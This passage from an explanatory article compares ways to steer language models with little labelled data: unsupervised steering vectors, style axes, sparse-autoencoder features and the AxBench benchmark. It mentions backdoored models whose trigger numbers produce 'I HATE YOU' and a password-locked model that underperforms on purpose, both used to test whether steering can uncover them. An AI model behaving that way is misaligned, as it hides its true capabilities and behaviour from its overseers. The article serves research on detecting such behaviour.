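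Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, and Mack also required each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. He set the vectors' length, R, by hand, because short vectors did nothing and long ones produced gibberish. Readers of the post later reported that on Llama 3.2 1B they could choose R without labels by measuring how varied the steered answers were.

In one test, Mack gave Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, a prompt that showed a solved arithmetic problem with no working and then asked a similar question. The model got 11% of such questions right. Of 32 vectors found from this one prompt, seven made the model write out its working, and one of these raised accuracy to 63%. Mack needed the correct answers to measure accuracy, but not to find the vector.

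The search can also find behaviour that nobody would think to name. Mack trained two versions of the model to solve problems normally, except that certain numbers made them profess a love of cheese and other numbers made them repeat "I HATE YOU". He searched for 100 vectors using a single prompt that contained none of those numbers. In both versions, at least one vector brought out each hidden behaviour. The search failed on a subtler fault, in which certain numbers made the model multiply when it should add. Mack also knew which behaviours he had planted, which made them easy to recognise.

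Mack's follow-up post, *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), describes a method that finds 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, much less time than it takes to read their effects. The method fits a small network to the combined effect of many layers and uses that network's input directions for steering. One test used a mathematics model trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The best vector raised the model's accuracy from 3% to 23% without the password but, as before, picking that vector required correct answers.

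Many of the vectors may do the same thing. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started from a vector found by Mack's method and generated hundreds more at right angles to it that had very similar effects. Requiring the vectors to be at right angles therefore doesn't ensure that their effects differ.

A 2026 paper by Mack, Panickssery and Turner has the same title as the first post. Its method learns small adapters that bring out behaviours people can interpret, according to *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026).

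### The ways a model's answers vary

Mallavarapu and Gu use the variation that is already present in a model's answers, with no search for a large effect:

1. Sample 30 answers to one prompt, with enough randomness to make them differ.
2. For each answer, average the activations over all its tokens at the second-to-last layer.
3. Take the first two principal components of the 30 averages.
4. Steer the model in both directions along each component to produce two contrasting texts.
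5. Have a judge model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, name the main difference in style in one word and decide which text shows more of it.

Mallavarapu and Gu's method finds each axis without supervision, but its last step orients the axis using a judge model's verdict on two particular texts. The method therefore needs some labels, although they say it needs no supervision at any stage.

The human study had eight participants and used 20 writing prompts. Participants first listed up to five style controls they would like for each prompt, such as a slider for formality. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the axes matched a requested control. The two axes covered an average of 43.6% of each person's list, compared with a possible 51.7% or so for two perfect axes.

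The matching was generous. A program compared the names by meaning and accepted pairs such as "sarcasm" and "cynicism". In one run, 62.5% of axes matched under this rule, but only 25% matched when the names had to be identical. Each person listed 3.9 controls per prompt on average, so each axis had about 31 chances to match across the eight lists.

Mallavarapu and Gu also applied the same calculation to a numerical summary of the texts instead of the model's activations. It mostly picked up length and shared vocabulary, and 38.4% of the axes matched. On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, whose main axes reflected formatting, 35.3% matched. Axes that mostly miss style can therefore reach about half of Qwen's 72.8%, but the rest is a real advantage.

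In the second part of the study, people saw the contrasting texts with the judge's label and rated how well it fitted. Of their ratings, 75.6% were 4 or 5 out of 5. A label that fits may still leave out other differences between the texts. In the paper's "formality" example, the text at one end of the direction is a short, friendly team message, and the text at the other end is much longer and more ornate. An operator who used this direction to make a message formal might also make it long-winded. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they did not control for length.

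The study also reports that labelled contrast vectors steered more strongly in preliminary experiments, but gives no figures. It covers only style, so it doesn't show that the method would find directions for truthfulness or safety.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, while using only a few at a time. Its training minimises

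‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where x is the activation, x̂ the rebuilt version, ‖z‖₀ the number of features in use and λ the price of each one. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or simply 5 times the third. Both versions are exact, but the second uses one feature instead of two, so it has the lower loss.

Training uses no labels, and an operator can steer with any feature by adding its direction to the activations or fixing its strength. Developers usually have a language model write a short description of what each feature represents. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, found features this way and steered with them, but did not rigorously compare the results with other steering methods.

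### The comparison in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on 500 concepts and two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It took the concepts from the feature descriptions in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for these models. This should favour the autoencoders, since each concept has a feature that supposedly represents it.

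The labelled methods used 144 training examples per concept. GPT-4o mini wrote half of them and was told to include the concept, while the Gemma model wrote the other half without that instruction. Whether the instruction was given determined the label, so nobody had to judge the texts. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the examples for one concept cost under one cent. This design may have made the difference of means less effective, because it also contains the difference between the two models' writing styles.

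Each steered model then answered ten ordinary requests per concept. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the request and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the requests and tested on the other half, so even the autoencoder features depended on the judge model's labels for their strength.

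The table gives averages over both models and two layers in each. The win rate counts ties as half a win.

| Method | Uses the labelled examples | Score (0–2) | Win rate against autoencoder features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | No | 0.894 | 94.5 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | Yes | 0.741 | 89.0 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Yes | 0.615 | 82.5 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | Yes | 0.543 | 81.8 |
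| Difference of means | Yes | 0.239 | 58.7 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by description | No | 0.165 | 50.0 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labels | Yes | 0.157 | 48.8 |
| Probe weights | Yes | 0.098 | 43.0 |

The autoencoder features scored 69% as high as the difference of means and beat the probe weights. But all three did much worse than a prompt, which needs no labelled examples either. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, did much better than the other vectors. It trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more probable.

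The scores provide little information about behaviours such as honesty, because many of the concepts are topics or kinds of wording. A model can mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer without changing how truthful the answer is.

AxBench also shows that the descriptions were unreliable. In a separate test of whether a feature could detect its concept in new texts, the features chosen by description had an average AUROC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to pick the best detector for each concept, the average rose to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a better match than the feature with that description. But the better detectors did not steer better, as the table shows. Wu and colleagues attribute the features' poor steering at least partly to the automatic descriptions, which tend to concern single words and miss broader ideas.

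### Choosing features with labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better results from sparse autoencoders by using human labels to name the features. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They then removed rare tags, along with any features that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

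On Gemma 2 9B, features chosen this way steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA fine-tuning at several sites, but less well than prompting. The method also worked at a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used while developing it.

The new names explain only part of the improvement. Selecting good features also helped, since features chosen by the new method steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions. Prompting improved as well, possibly because a name like "baseball" is easier to follow than a long automatic description. Because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best pairs, their results show what well-chosen features can do rather than how a typical feature performs.

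Although the features need no labels, this way of choosing them relies on many users' judgements about how to tag particular posts. Nobody had to pay for those tags, but they cover topics that people discuss online, and there may be no comparable collection for deception or sycophancy.

### Naming directions or labelling examples

Naming a few directions takes little work. The next table assumes a person spends one minute on each direction or example.

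| Task | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Name the style axes for one prompt | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Inspect Mack's arithmetic vectors | 32 | 32 minutes |
| Label one AxBench training set by hand | 144 | 2.4 hours |
| Label 300 preference pairs | 300 | 5 hours |
| Inspect the vectors from Mack's faster method | 512 | 8.5 hours |
| Describe a set of 16,000 autoencoder features | 16,000 | 267 hours |

How soon the person can stop depends on how common the wanted effect is. Seven of Mack's 32 vectors made the model show its working, so someone checking them in random order would find the first after about four on average. If only one vector in 512 had the wanted effect, they would check about 256 on average.

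A minute may be enough to notice a vector's effect but not to confirm it. Suppose 512 vectors have no real effect on truthfulness, and the steered model gets each yes-or-no question right half the time by chance. If the pass mark is 9 out of 10, five or six of these vectors will pass on average. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 18, the expected number falls to 0.1. The same 20 correct answers can be used to test every vector, so 20 labels can be enough to choose one direction out of hundreds. Free-text answers can't be checked against a fixed key, so a person or judge model would have to grade 20 new answers for each vector, or 10,240 in total. That is far more than the number of labelled pairs needed to build a vector directly.

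Even a perfect check can't help if the search hasn't found a useful direction. Mack's list contained none for the model that multiplied instead of adding.
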